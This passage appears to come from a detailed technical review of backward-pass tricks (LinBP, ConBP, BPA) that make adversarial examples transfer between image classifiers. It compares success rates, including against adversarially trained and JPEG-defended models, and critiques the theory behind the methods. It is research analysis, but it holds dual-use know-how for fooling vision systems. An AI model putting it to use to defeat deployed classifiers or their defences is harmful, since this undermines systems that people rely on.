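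Examples built with LinBP on the ResNet-50 fooled an Inception model trained with this defence 76.06% of the time at a budget of 0.1, 31.32% at 0.05 and 14.32% at 0.03. ILA, the next best method, reached 61.46%, 25.56% and 12.74%. On the ordinary Inception v3, LinBP with I-FGSM reached 93.84%, 61.02% and 30.80%. The defence roughly halves the success rate at the two smaller budgets but helps much less at the largest one. LinBP's lead over ILA on the defended model shrinks from almost 15 points at 0.1 to 1.6 at 0.03.

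The third reviewer thought one hardened victim model was not enough and asked for one trained on PGD examples. Guo and colleagues added a ResNet trained this way, which misclassified 48.60%, 39.92% and 37.10% of the LinBP examples at the three perturbation budgets. With ILA, the figures were 42.30%, 37.82% and 36.60%.

These are error rates rather than success rates, so they may include images the network gets wrong without any attack. The paper does not give the network's error rate on unaltered images. The error rate barely changes between budgets of 0.03 and 0.05, and the two methods are only half a point apart at 0.03, so ordinary mistakes may make up much of the total. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well LinBP works against this defence at the smaller budgets.

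### Targeted attacks

The first reviewer also asked for targeted attacks, and the supplement includes them for all four source networks. The table gives success rates at 16/255 for three of those networks, with PGD as the base attack.

| Source network | Tested on | PGD alone | ILA | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | the source itself | 98.82% | 97.70% | 99.98% |
| VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | victims, average | 63.85% | 88.18% | 90.42% |
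| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | the source itself | 100.00% | 27.98% | 99.16% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | victims, average | 0.23% | 0.47% | 6.74% |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | the source itself | 99.98% | 2.02% | 4.26% |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | victims, average | 0.14% | 0.43% | 0.33% |

On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks from VGG-19 succeed on nine out of ten images with LinBP. For attacks from ResNet-18, LinBP raises the average success rate from 60.82% to 65.30% but lowers the rate on WRN from 84.34% to 73.14%, with smaller drops on ResNeXt and DenseNet.

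Targeted examples rarely transfer on ImageNet, even with LinBP. From the ResNet-50, LinBP succeeds almost thirty times as often as plain PGD, but its average success rate is only 6.74%, ranging from 2.66% on Inception v3 to 13.42% on DenseNet. The average falls to 0.98% at 8/255 and 0.06% at 4/255. Targeted transfer is rarer than on CIFAR-10 partly because ImageNet has more classes. A random wrong answer matches the target one time in 999 on ImageNet, compared with one time in nine on CIFAR-10.

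The results from Inception v3 are worse, because LinBP mostly fails to reach the target class even on the source network, where plain PGD almost always succeeds. Untargeted LinBP attacks fool the same network 99.98% of the time at this budget, so the LinBP gradient still moves the image away from the correct class but rarely to a chosen one. A larger budget does not help, since the targeted success rate on the source is 4.04% at 4/255, 6.08% at 8/255 and 4.26% at 16/255.

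Guo and colleagues do not explain this failure. LinBP does not follow the true gradient, so its steps may not reduce the loss for the target class. Such errors matter more in a targeted attack, where only one class counts as success, than in an untargeted attack, where any of 999 does. Inception's parallel paths may add to the problem if the rescaling does not balance them well. However, ILA keeps the ReLU derivatives and also mostly fails on this source at 16/255. It does better at smaller budgets, reaching 14.54% at 8/255 and 52.48% at 4/255, where LinBP still fails. If both methods started at the same layer, as in the main experiments, that layer may be a poor choice for targeted attacks on Inception v3. Starting LinBP at later layers would test this.

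## Other substitutes for the ReLU derivative, and why the method works

In the backward pass, LinBP gives every ReLU from the start layer upwards a derivative of 1, whether the unit is on or off. Guo and colleagues attribute the better transfer of the resulting adversarial examples to linearity. If they are right, examples made with derivatives that vary should transfer less well than those made with LinBP. Two groups have tried such derivatives, each to support a different explanation.

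Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attribute poor transferability to the jump in the ReLU's derivative from 0 to 1 at an input of zero. Their method, ConBP, uses a derivative that rises gradually. Wang, Tong and He point instead to the zero derivatives, which keep part of the gradient from reaching the image. Their Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) changes the derivatives of both ReLUs and max-pooling layers. Like LinBP, both methods leave the forward pass unchanged. The table gives each rule's ReLU derivative at four inputs.

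| Backward rule | Input −2 | Input −0.5 | Input 0.5 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LinBP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ConBP, β = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| BPA | −0.09 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.09 |

ConBP and BPA both let some gradient through units that are off, but less than LinBP does. Below an input of about −1.28, BPA's derivative is slightly negative, so it passes back a small fraction of the gradient with its sign flipped.

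### A smooth derivative instead of a constant one

ConBP takes its derivative from softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how sharp the bend is:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z}), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}'(z) = \sigma(\beta z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}.$$

ConBP's derivative approaches the ReLU's step from 0 to 1 when $\beta$ is very large, and flattens into a constant 1/2 as $\beta$ goes to zero. In a plain chain of layers, a sign-based attack produces the same result with a constant 1/2 as with LinBP's constant 1, so LinBP is a limiting case of ConBP.

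Zhang, Benz and colleagues reasoned that if ConBP transferred worse than LinBP, linearity must be at least part of why LinBP transfers well, and that if ConBP did as well or better, a continuous derivative would be enough to explain it. They first compared the two on a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, because a plain network has no residual branches to rescale. They set $\beta$ to 0.5, used I-FGSM as the base attack and varied how many of the later ReLUs they changed. Plain I-FGSM fooled the six victim models 37.66% of the time on average.

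| ReLUs changed | LinBP, source | LinBP, victims | ConBP, source | ConBP, victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 38.50% | 100% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 100% | 46.67% | 100% | 41.64% |
| 7 | 93% | 43.00% | 100% | 45.83% |
| 9 | 92% | 23.68% | 100% | 46.33% |
| 15 | 66% | 17.50% | 100% | 54.64% |

At the top of the table, LinBP leads ConBP by five points with three ReLUs changed, so Zhang, Benz and colleagues' conclusion that ConBP is consistently equal or better is too strong there. That gap could be chance, because almost all the individual success rates in the paper are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test images. ConBP's 37-point lead in the bottom row is too large to be chance, and its best setting beats LinBP's best setting by eight points.

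On a ResNet-50, they ran both methods with and without Guo and colleagues' rescaling of the residual branches. At a budget of 0.05, LinBP reached an average success rate of 45.8% without rescaling and ConBP reached 75.2%; with rescaling, the rates were 73.4% and 82.4%. Rescaling thus shrinks ConBP's lead from 29 points to nine at this budget, and from 29 points to ten at a budget of 0.03.

By its formula, ConBP's derivative is about 1/2 near zero, so a gradient that passes through two ReLUs in a residual branch is about a quarter as long as with LinBP. This keeps the branch's gradient small without any rescaling, which protects the skip connection's share of the total gradient. Most of ConBP's lead in the comparison without rescaling probably comes from this rather than from smoothness. ConBP also kept a small lead when each method supplied the starting example for ILA, with 86.2% against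 83.8% at 0.05.

### Is smoothness the cause?

The ConBP experiments show that a substitute derivative can improve transfer without being constant. They do not isolate the effect of smoothness, because ConBP both removes the derivative's jump at zero and lets gradient through units that are off. The improvement could also come from losing less gradient.

Smoothness also doesn't easily explain LinBP's results in the VGG-19 table. LinBP replaces the ReLU derivative with a constant, which is perfectly smooth, yet with 15 changed ReLUs it succeeds less than half as often as the ordinary derivative, which jumps at zero. This is probably because the LinBP gradient loses information about the image when the linear part starts too early. ConBP's derivative still varies with each unit's input, so the backward pass keeps some of that information however many ReLUs ConBP changes.

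The experiments do not rule out a milder form of the linearity explanation either. With $\beta = 0.5$, ConBP's derivative ranges only from 0.27 to 0.73 for inputs between −2 and 2, so it is closer to a constant than ReLU's step from 0 to 1. This makes ConBP's backward pass more linear than the standard one, but less linear than LinBP's. Testing several values of $\beta$, with the start layer chosen separately for each, would show whether transfer peaks between the step and the constant.

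*Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* (2025) offers some indirect support for smoothness. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a curve for each connection instead of using a fixed activation function for every unit. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between these networks, which the paper attributes to abrupt changes in their derivatives. The variant built from sine and cosine curves had the steepest loss surface and the least transferable examples. But the curves are also part of the forward pass, so the networks differ in what they compute as well as in how an attacker differentiates them.

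### Lost gradient

Wang and colleagues call it truncation when a ReLU or max-pooling layer multiplies part of the gradient by zero. They hypothesise that truncation weakens the link between the input gradient and the loss, and so reduces transfer. To check this, they added zeros to the ResNet-50's backward pass or turned zeros into ones. The paper's appendix lists the results for what appears to be MI-FGSM (I-FGSM with momentum).

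Deleting a random half of the gradient entries between two stages of the network lowered the average success rate on nine victim models from 26.7% to 25.2%, and deleting 90% lowered it to 20.1%. These drops fit the hypothesis, but they are small given how many entries were deleted. Random deletions probably partly cancel out over ten attack steps if each step deletes different entries, whereas a ReLU mask tends to remove the same units at every step.

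The table gives averages of the appendix figures for the opposite test, in which random zeros in the ReLU or max-pooling derivatives became ones.

| Share of zeros replaced | ReLU | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| 30% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| 100% | 32.3% | 26.0% |

For ReLUs, setting every derivative to one, as LinBP does, is not clearly the best choice in these results. Transfer stops improving once about half the zeros are replaced with ones, and the highest average, reached when 60% are replaced, is less than 0.2 points above the average for all ones. Replacing half the zeros raises transfer by nearly six points, while randomly deleting half the gradient entries lowers it by only 1.5. The two experiments change different layers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the damage to transfer depends less on how much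 gradient is lost than on which units lose it.

This experiment is also evidence against smoothness as the reason the method works. If half the zeros become ones at random, the derivative for a negative input is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. Even its average over many draws jumps from 0.5 to 1 at an input of zero. Yet the adversarial examples transfer as well as they do with a constant derivative.

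For max-pooling, average transfer peaks when about 30% of the zeros are replaced. When all of them are replaced, it ends slightly below the level reached with the standard derivative, although Wang and colleagues write that it ends above. At that point, all six ordinary victims were harder to fool than with the standard derivative, while three adversarially trained ones were easier to fool. The gain at 30% depends on the base attack. With PGD, the average success rate at 30% was 17.6%, the same as without any replacement.

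### The derivatives in BPA

Wang and colleagues conclude that a good substitute should reduce truncation but still depend on the size of each unit's input. For ReLUs they use the derivative of SiLU, an activation function that multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1 + z(1-\sigma(z))\big).$$

This substitute is almost equal to the ordinary ReLU derivative for inputs above about 5 or below about -5. Between those values, a unit whose input is just below zero passes back nearly half of the gradient, and that share shrinks toward zero as the input becomes more negative.

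The difference matters in the invented two-pixel network used earlier to illustrate LinBP, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+3x_2-1.2)$ at the point $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. LinBP lowers the first pixel and raises the second. This is the better move when the offset is 1.2, but not when it is 2.2, because the second unit then receives −1.2 instead of −0.2 and stays off.

With the SiLU derivative, the second unit has a weight of 0.40 at an input of −0.2 and 0.02 at −1.2. The backward pass gives $(2.48,\ -0.16)$ with the smaller offset and $(2.10,\ 0.99)$ with the larger one, so the attack makes the better move in both cases. ConBP with $\beta = 0.5$ gives the second unit weights of 0.48 and 0.35 and makes the same mistake as LinBP. With $\beta = 1$, it would be right in both cases. How well either rule works therefore depends on the typical size of the inputs to a network's ReLUs.

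For max-pooling, BPA shares the gradient among all positions in a window $w$ according to their values:

$$\frac{e^{t z_j}}{\sum_{v \in w} e^{t v}}.$$

The shares within a window add up to 1. If windows overlap, a position receives the sum of its shares. The temperature $t$ controls how evenly the rule divides the gradient. For a window with the values 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the standard rule sends the whole gradient to the first position. With $t = 10$, the setting for ResNet-50, the shares are about 72%, 26%, 1% and 0.5%. With $t = 1$, the setting for VGG-19, they are about 31%, 28%, 21% and 19%.

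Transfer from the ResNet-50 improved as $t$ rose from 0 and levelled off at about 10. Wang and colleagues note that even $t = 0$, which divides the gradient equally within each pooling window, did better than ordinary MI-FGSM. The SiLU rule was active in the same runs and is enough to explain that gain, so the result is little evidence about pooling. Dividing the gradient equally differs from using a derivative of all ones only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect sign-based attacks. When the ReLUs were unchanged, a derivative of all ones did slightly worse than the standard pooling rule.

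### How much BPA adds

The main experiments use 5,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 as the source, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The victims are six ordinary networks and three trained with ensemble adversarial training. On DenseNet, PGD succeeds 36.86% of the time with the standard gradient, 59.34% with LinBP and 70.70% with BPA. The table gives averages over all nine victims for five base attacks. VMI-FGSM adds momentum and corrects each gradient using 20 points near the current image. SSA makes random changes to the image's frequency components before computing the gradient.

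| Base attack | Standard | SGM | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 26.9% | 34.8% | 35.8% | 47.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.2% | 48.5% | 45.2% | 53.5% |
| ILA | 30.5% | 36.2% | 38.1% | 47.3% |
| SSA | 33.3% | 41.8% | 44.2% | 46.5% |

BPA has the highest average with every base attack, though it leads LinBP by only about two points with SSA. SGM, which shrinks the gradient through residual branches, overtakes LinBP on all nine victim models when the base attack is VMI-FGSM. With that attack, LinBP does slightly worse than the standard gradient on two of the adversarially trained victims.

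BPA also leads when a defence processes the image before classification. With PGD as the base attack, the success rate against JPEG compression is 11.04% with the standard gradient, 15.76% with LinBP and 22.52% with BPA. The paper's appendix covers further base attacks, but its figures for two of them are identical, so that part is unreliable.

BPA changes two kinds of layer and LinBP only one, so the main results do not show whether SiLU is a better substitute for the ReLU derivative. Wang and colleagues separated the two changes on the ResNet-50, again with averages over the nine victims:

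| ReLU derivative | Max-pooling derivative | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 17.6% | 26.9% |
| LinBP | Standard | 29.3% | 35.8% |
| SiLU | Standard | 31.0% | 40.1% |
| Standard | Softmax | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| SiLU | Softmax | 37.1% | 47.0% |

With PGD, the SiLU derivative is only 1.7 points better than LinBP, so most of BPA's lead of nearly eight points comes from its treatment of a single max-pooling layer near the input. With MI-FGSM, the ReLU rule contributes more. LinBP has one advantage in this comparison because it rescales the residual branches, a step that Wang and colleagues do not describe in BPA. Combining the two methods raises the PGD average to 42.5%. Wang and colleagues do not say which ReLU derivative the combination uses, but the improvement may come from LinBP's rescaling.

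Changing only the last ReLU improved BPA's transfer a good deal. Changing more ReLUs improved it further for most victim models but slightly reduced it for a few, such as PNASNet. Wang and colleagues chose the same start layer as LinBP.

### A weak baseline on VGG-19

With VGG-19 as the source, BPA's lead over LinBP is much larger. On ImageNet, PGD's average success rate is 14.1% with the standard gradient, 15.0% with LinBP and 29.3% with BPA. VGG-19 has five max-pooling layers, so a method that corrects the gradient through pooling should help it more. In targeted attacks with PGD, LinBP lowers the success rate on DenseNet from 3.80% to 3.44%, while BPA raises it to 19.44%. Wang and colleagues suggest that LinBP's gradient is too imprecise in a network without skip connections.

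However, these LinBP figures are hard to reconcile with the original ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wang and colleagues report an average of 52.4% for PGD, 54.1% with LinBP and 59.1% with BPA, so LinBP added only 1.7 points. Guo and colleagues tested the same five victim models at a slightly smaller budget. Their I-FGSM baseline was nearly the same, but LinBP added 27 points.

Using ten attack steps instead of 100 may explain part of this. An unsuitable start layer could explain the rest, since Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that LinBP helped on VGG-19 when it changed seven ReLUs but hurt when it changed nine. Until someone repeats the comparison with the original settings, BPA's advantage on VGG-19 is less certain than its advantage on ResNet-50.

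### Does truncation make the gradient imprecise?

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the link between gradient and loss directly. Their "relevance" is the change in loss after a step along the computed vector, divided by the step size $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{L(x + \epsilon\,\tilde\nabla_x L) - L(x)}{\epsilon}.$$

It averaged 149.23 for the standard gradient and 240.51 for BPA over 1,000 images on the ResNet-50. They take this as support for the idea that truncation makes the gradient's direction imprecise.

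But the measure depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. For a small $\epsilon$, a vector twice as long gives twice the relevance, and replacing zeros with nonzero values tends to make the vector longer. Among vectors of equal length, none raises the loss more than the true gradient for a very small step, so the standard gradient is not imprecise in that sense. BPA could still give a better direction for a larger step. Showing this would require giving both vectors the same length, or taking their signs as the attack does, and comparing the losses at realistic step sizes.

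### Interactions between pixels

The third explanation comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who argue that LinBP transfers better because it reduces interactions between regions of the perturbation. Let $v(S)$ be the rise in the source network's loss when the attacker applies only the regions in the set $S$. The interaction between regions $a$ and $b$ is

$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S\cup\{a,b\}) - v(S\cup\{a\}) - v(S\cup\{b\}) + v(S)\big],$$

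where the average runs over sets of the other regions. If $a$ alone raises the loss by 1, $b$ alone by 2 and both together by 5, whatever else the attacker applies, then their interaction is 2.

To explain why large interactions should hurt transfer, Zhang, Wang and colleagues connect them to how the source network ranks the wrong classes. If the network gives one wrong class a much higher probability than the others, the attack pushes the image towards that class, but another network may rank a different wrong class highest. The researchers prove that, for single-step attacks, spreading probability more evenly over the wrong classes leads to smaller interactions. This part of the explanation is hard to apply to LinBP, because LinBP doesn't change the forward pass and so starts from the same class probabilities as the standard attack.

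The proof about LinBP uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. If one approximates the loss by its first and second derivatives, the interaction between two pixels is $r_a H_{ab} r_b$, and the sum over all pairs is

$$\sum_{a,b} I_{ab} = r^T H r.$$

The sum, which includes a term for each pixel paired with itself, is large when the perturbation lies in directions in which the loss curves strongly upwards.

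An iterated attack favours those directions. Along an eigenvector of $H$, the curvature is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After infinitely many tiny steps with a combined step size of $T$, the perturbation's component in that direction is the initial gradient's component times $(e^{\lambda T}-1)/\lambda$. A single step of size $T$ multiplies the gradient's component by $T$. With $T = 1$, the iterated attack's factor is 6.4 when $\lambda = 3$ and 1.05 when $\lambda = 0.1$, while the single step's factor is 1 in both cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then expand the LinBP perturbation in the same eigenvectors and prove that its total interaction is no larger than that of an ordinary iterated perturbation of the same length.

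The result depends on several simplifications. Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave out the sign function and the clipping, although FGSM and I-FGSM depend on both. They let the number of steps go to infinity and consider only two classes. LinBP also has no Hessian of its own because, as they acknowledge, its forward and backward passes belong to different functions, so they use the Hessian of the ordinary network.

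Another assumption is that the perturbation hardly changes which ReLUs are on. This removes the main reason to expect LinBP to help, which is that the perturbation may turn on units that are currently off.

With two classes and fixed masks, the inequality also turns out to say very little. The loss then depends on the image only through one score, the difference between the two logits. Let $w$ be the gradient of that score and $p$ the probability of the correct class. The formulas in the paper give

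$$H = p(1-p)\,w w^T, \qquad r^T H r = p(1-p)\,(w^T r)^2.$$

The standard gradient points along $w$ or directly against it, and so does the perturbation from an ordinary iterated attack. For a fixed length, this direction maximizes $(w^T r)^2$, so no other perturbation of that length can have a larger total interaction. This bound applies to LinBP's perturbations, but it applies equally to random noise, which does not transfer.

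The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. For each of 50 ImageNet images, Zhang, Wang and colleagues built many perturbations of equal length. They found a strong negative correlation between interactions and the damage to victim networks. They then subtracted a penalty for interactions from the attack's objective. With a ResNet-34 as the source and a budget of 16/255, the penalty raised PGD's success rate on a DenseNet-201 from 63.5% to 88.5%.

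Reducing interactions can thus improve transfer, at least in these attacks. But this may not be why LinBP works, since a method could reduce interactions as a side effect of following a different direction. A better test would be to measure interactions for LinBP, ConBP and BPA perturbations of equal length and check whether they predict which method transfers best.

### Telling the explanations apart

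All the explanations fit the finding that LinBP transfers better than the standard gradient. Nearly all of them also fit ConBP's success, because ConBP's derivative is smoother than the ReLU's, closer to a constant, and nonzero for units that are off. BPA's SiLU derivative also has these three properties for inputs near zero. BPA's small lead over LinBP on the ResNet-50 is evidence only against the strict view that the most linear backward pass is best.

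Smoothness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer. Randomly replacing zeros in the ReLU derivative restores gradient and improves transfer, even though the derivative still has a jump. Transfer collapses when LinBP is applied over 15 ReLUs of VGG-19, which removes the jump and restores all the gradient. Restoring as much gradient as possible is therefore not the right rule either. The max-pooling experiment also suggests this, since a derivative of all ones lets through the most gradient but does worse than a moderate amount of replacement.

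A narrower version of the lost-gradient explanation fits these results best. Units that are off should contribute to the gradient, but the backward pass must still depend on the image. ConBP's formula happens to match this idea. If one adds logistic noise of scale $1/\beta$ to a unit's input $z$, the unit is on with probability $\sigma(\beta z)$. ConBP thus weights each unit by its chance of being on after a random disturbance, which could represent a larger attack step or the differences between two networks.

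This would also explain why LinBP adds less to VMI-FGSM than to MI-FGSM. VMI-FGSM already uses gradients from 20 points near the image, and some units that are off at the image are on at those points. LinBP's average gain over the standard gradient falls from 9.0 points with MI-FGSM to 4.0 with VMI-FGSM, while SGM's gain falls only from 7.9 to 7.3. SGM changes the balance between residual branches and skip connections, so sampling nearby points should not replace its effect. Nobody has tested this interpretation, and the two base attacks may differ in other relevant ways.

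The ReLU derivative jumps at zero and blocks gradient through units that are off. Comparing attacks with two substitute derivatives would show which of these matters more. The first derivative would be 0.5 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, which keeps a jump but lets gradient through units that are off. The second would be zero for negative inputs and rise smoothly to 1 for positive ones. Both attacks would need to use the same start layer and rescale the residual branches to the same length.

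## Stronger attacks on the source network: convergence theory and tests

Guo and colleagues designed LinBP for transfer, but in many cases it fools the source network more often than the true gradient does. It raises the success rate of FGSM on the VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 from 66.68% to 92.50% at a budget of 0.03. They note that ILA had shown the same effect.

The result is odd because an attacker with full access to a network can compute its exact gradient, which is the best direction for a very small step. In a 2024 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, Li and colleagues tried to show mathematically why LinBP can still do better, both in white-box attacks and in training. Yiwen Guo is an author of both this paper and the original LinBP paper, so the theory does not come from an independent group.

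### A two-layer model with a known target

The theory concerns a network with one ReLU layer,

$$g(x) = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),$$

with $d_1$ inputs, $d_2$ hidden units and $d_3$ outputs. All the weights in $W$ and $V$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the network has learned nothing. The attack has a fixed target, an "optimal adversarial example" $x^\star$, and tries to match the network's output at that point by lowering the squared loss

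$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|g(x)-g(x^\star)\|_2^2.$$

With this loss, the LinBP vector is

$$W^T V^T V\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx^\star)\big).$$

The standard gradient also has the ReLU mask at $x$ between $W^T$ and $V^T$.

Li and colleagues average both over the random weights. With $\Theta$ for the angle between $x$ and $x^\star$, they obtain

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{standard:}\quad & \frac{d_2}{2}(x-x^\star) + \frac{d_2}{2\pi}\left(\Theta x^\star - \frac{\|x^\star\|}{\|x\|}\sin\Theta\; x\right),\\
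\text{LinBP:}\quad & \frac{d_2}{2}(x-x^\star).
\end{aligned}$$

On average, then, a LinBP step points directly towards $x^\star$, while a standard step is shorter and slightly off that direction. The difference comes from units that are on at $x^\star$ but off at $x$. These units contribute to the error because they affect the target output, but the standard gradient cannot pass back through them. A random unit is in this state with probability $\Theta/2\pi$. If $x$ and $x^\star$ are perpendicular, that is a quarter of all units and half of those on at $x^\star$.

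Suppose the two points are perpendicular and both have length 1. In units of $d_2$, the average standard gradient is $0.341x - 0.25x^\star$ and the average LinBP vector is $0.5x - 0.5x^\star$. The LinBP vector is 1.67 times as long (0.707 versus 0.423), but the two directions differ by only about 9 degrees. The same formulas give the following values for points of length 1 at other angles.

| Angle between $x$ and $x^\star$ | LinBP length divided by standard length | Angle between the two average vectors |
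|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.31 | 2° |
| 90° | 1.67 | 9° |
| 135° | 1.91 | 12° |

So in this model LinBP mainly takes longer steps. FGSM and I-FGSM don't use the length of the gradient, and the 9-degree difference in direction matters little to their results. If the entries of $x$ and $x^\star$ are independent normal draws with the same spread, the two average vectors disagree in sign at only about 5% of the entries. That is a small change compared with the 26-point gain for FGSM on VGG-19.

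The true gradient is the best direction for lowering the loss with a tiny step, but the theorem measures progress by distance to $x^\star$. The averages also show how LinBP can make more progress by this measure. In the perpendicular case, a LinBP step lowers the average loss about 1% less than a standard step of the same length, but it brings $x$ about 1% closer to $x^\star$ per unit of length.

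### The convergence theorem

The attack in the theorem repeats

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(x^{(t)})\big),$$

which resembles I-FGSM but uses the gradient itself and not its sign. Each entry of $x^\star$ comes from a normal distribution with any mean and spread, and each entry of the starting point from one with mean zero. Let $x^{(t)}$ be the result after $t$ steps with the standard gradient and $\tilde{x}^{(t)}$ the result with LinBP. Theorem 1 states that, for a small enough step size $\eta$,

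$$\mathbb{E}\|x^\star - \tilde{x}^{(t)}\|_1 \le \mathbb{E}\|x^\star - x^{(t)}\|_1.$$

The distance here is the sum of the absolute differences over all entries.

Without clipping, the proof is easy to follow. Each average LinBP step multiplies the remaining distance to $x^\star$ by $1-\eta d_2/2$. The standard attack shrinks it by the same factor but adds a multiple of the vector

$$p_j = \Theta_j x^\star - \frac{\|x^\star\|}{\|x^{(j)}\|}\sin\Theta_j\; x^{(j)}$$

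at step $j$. On average this extra term points away from the attack's progress, so the standard attack falls behind. Clipping doesn't change the order, because an entry that reaches the edge of the budget stays there under both rules.

The argument works only if the extra terms never become large enough to push an entry past its target. This is the exact meaning of "small enough". For every entry $i$ and every number of steps $m$ up to $t$, the theorem requires

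$$\left|\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{\eta d_2}{2\pi}\Big(1-\frac{\eta d_2}{2}\Big)^{m-1-j}p_{j,i}\right| < \left|\Big(1-\frac{\eta d_2}{2}\Big)^m\big(x^\star_i - x^{(0)}_i\big)\right|.$$

Li and colleagues could not solve this condition for $\eta$. They observe that it is more likely to hold for a small $t$, and expect LinBP's advantage to be clearer in attacks, which take at most a few hundred steps, than in training, which can take tens of thousands. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so LinBP could keep its advantage after the condition fails.

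For any fixed step size, the condition also fails whenever some entry of the starting point is very close to the target, which is almost certain with thousands of pixels. The theorem's average includes these cases even though its condition excludes them. This flaw is probably minor, because such entries contribute little to the total distance.

The formulas for the average gradients seem to lack a factor of $d_3$. The proof of the lemma behind them sets the expected sum of $d_3$ squared standard normal weights to 1, when it should be $d_3$. Correcting this multiplies both average vectors by $d_3$, so their ratio and the angle between them stay the same. However, the step size $\eta$ would have to be smaller to satisfy the same condition, by a factor of ten in a network with ten outputs.

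### Simulated attacks

To test the theorem, Li and colleagues attacked ten random networks with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. The entries of $x^\star$ had mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and those of the starting point had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a step size of 0.001 and a budget of 0.25, the LinBP examples approached $x^\star$ faster over the 100 steps.

The LinBP vectors were about 1.65 times as long as the standard gradients, and their largest entries were about 1.60 times as large. The length ratio is close to the 1.67 in the perpendicular example, but partly by coincidence, because $x^\star$ starts out about 2.2 times as long as $x$ in the simulation, and the formulas give a ratio of 2.1 for these lengths.

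Longer steps can't explain all of LinBP's advantage, so the direction of its updates must help too. Li and colleagues repeated the attack with every update scaled to the same length, and again with every update scaled to have the same largest entry. LinBP still came closer to $x^\star$ both times.

The target $x^\star$ in these runs is far outside the budget. Given the stated distributions, only about 8% of its entries lie within 0.25 of the starting point. The total distance to $x^\star$ starts at about 196 on average, and no attack within the budget could reduce it below about 172. The name "optimal adversarial example" is therefore somewhat misleading, since the attacker is not allowed to use $x^\star$.

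### What the averages hide

The average gradients are exact only for the first step. After that, $x$ depends on the network's weights, because the attack has used them to choose its step. The proof still uses the average gradient at every step, as if the weights were redrawn each time. The two cases might be close in a very wide network, but the simulated networks are narrow. In each simulated network, every LinBP vector lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional input space, because the error passes back through only ten outputs. The average vector, by contrast, points straight at $x^\star$.

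Averaging over networks also makes the two rules look more alike than they are in any one network. If half the units are off and their contributions to the gradient are unrelated in direction to those of the active units, the LinBP vector is about 45 degrees from the standard one. The angle falls to 9 degrees only after averaging cancels the differences between networks. A real attacker faces a single network, where the larger angle could help or hurt the attack.

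LinBP benefits from the averaging in another way. Its main theoretical weakness is that it usually doesn't follow the gradient of any function, so even a tiny step can make the attack worse. If one averages over the output weights $V$ alone, $V^TV$ becomes a multiple of the identity matrix, and the LinBP vector becomes a multiple of

$$W^T\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx^\star)\big).$$

This is the gradient of

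$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)\|_2^2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx^\star)^T Wx,$$

which is convex in $x$ and has a minimum at $x^\star$. The theory thus turns LinBP into ordinary descent on a function without bad local minima. For this to be roughly true of a particular network, it would need many more outputs than hidden units. Image classifiers are usually built the other way round, and on CIFAR-10 they have just ten outputs.

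The goal of the attack is also unrealistic. An attacker who knew the output at $x^\star$ would be close to carrying out a targeted attack with every logit specified in advance. In an untargeted attack, many different perturbations can succeed, including ones that end far from a chosen $x^\star$, and one that ends close to it can still fail.

Finally, the model has only one ReLU layer to ignore, so it doesn't show what happens as LinBP ignores more of them, which matters a great deal in practice. LinBP fooled the source network much less often when Zhang, Benz and colleagues applied it to 15 ReLUs of a VGG-19 instead of one, and it did slightly worse than plain PGD on Inception v3 at the smallest budget. LinBP is therefore not always stronger in white-box attacks, whatever the theorem implies for random two-layer networks.

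### White-box attacks on trained networks

Li and colleagues also attacked four trained CIFAR-10 networks with I-FGSM, using only test images that the networks classified correctly. They tried five and ten steps at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, always with a step size of 2/255.

| Steps | Budget | Gradient | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 or 0.1 | standard | 71.37% | 66.97% | 58.25% | 91.88% |
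| 5 | 0.05 or 0.1 | LinBP | 97.80% | 90.23% | 82.56% | 99.85% |
| 10 | 0.05 | standard | 90.99% | 86.25% | 82.94% | 98.56% |
| 10 | 0.05 | LinBP | 99.90% | 98.67% | 96.31% | 100.0% |
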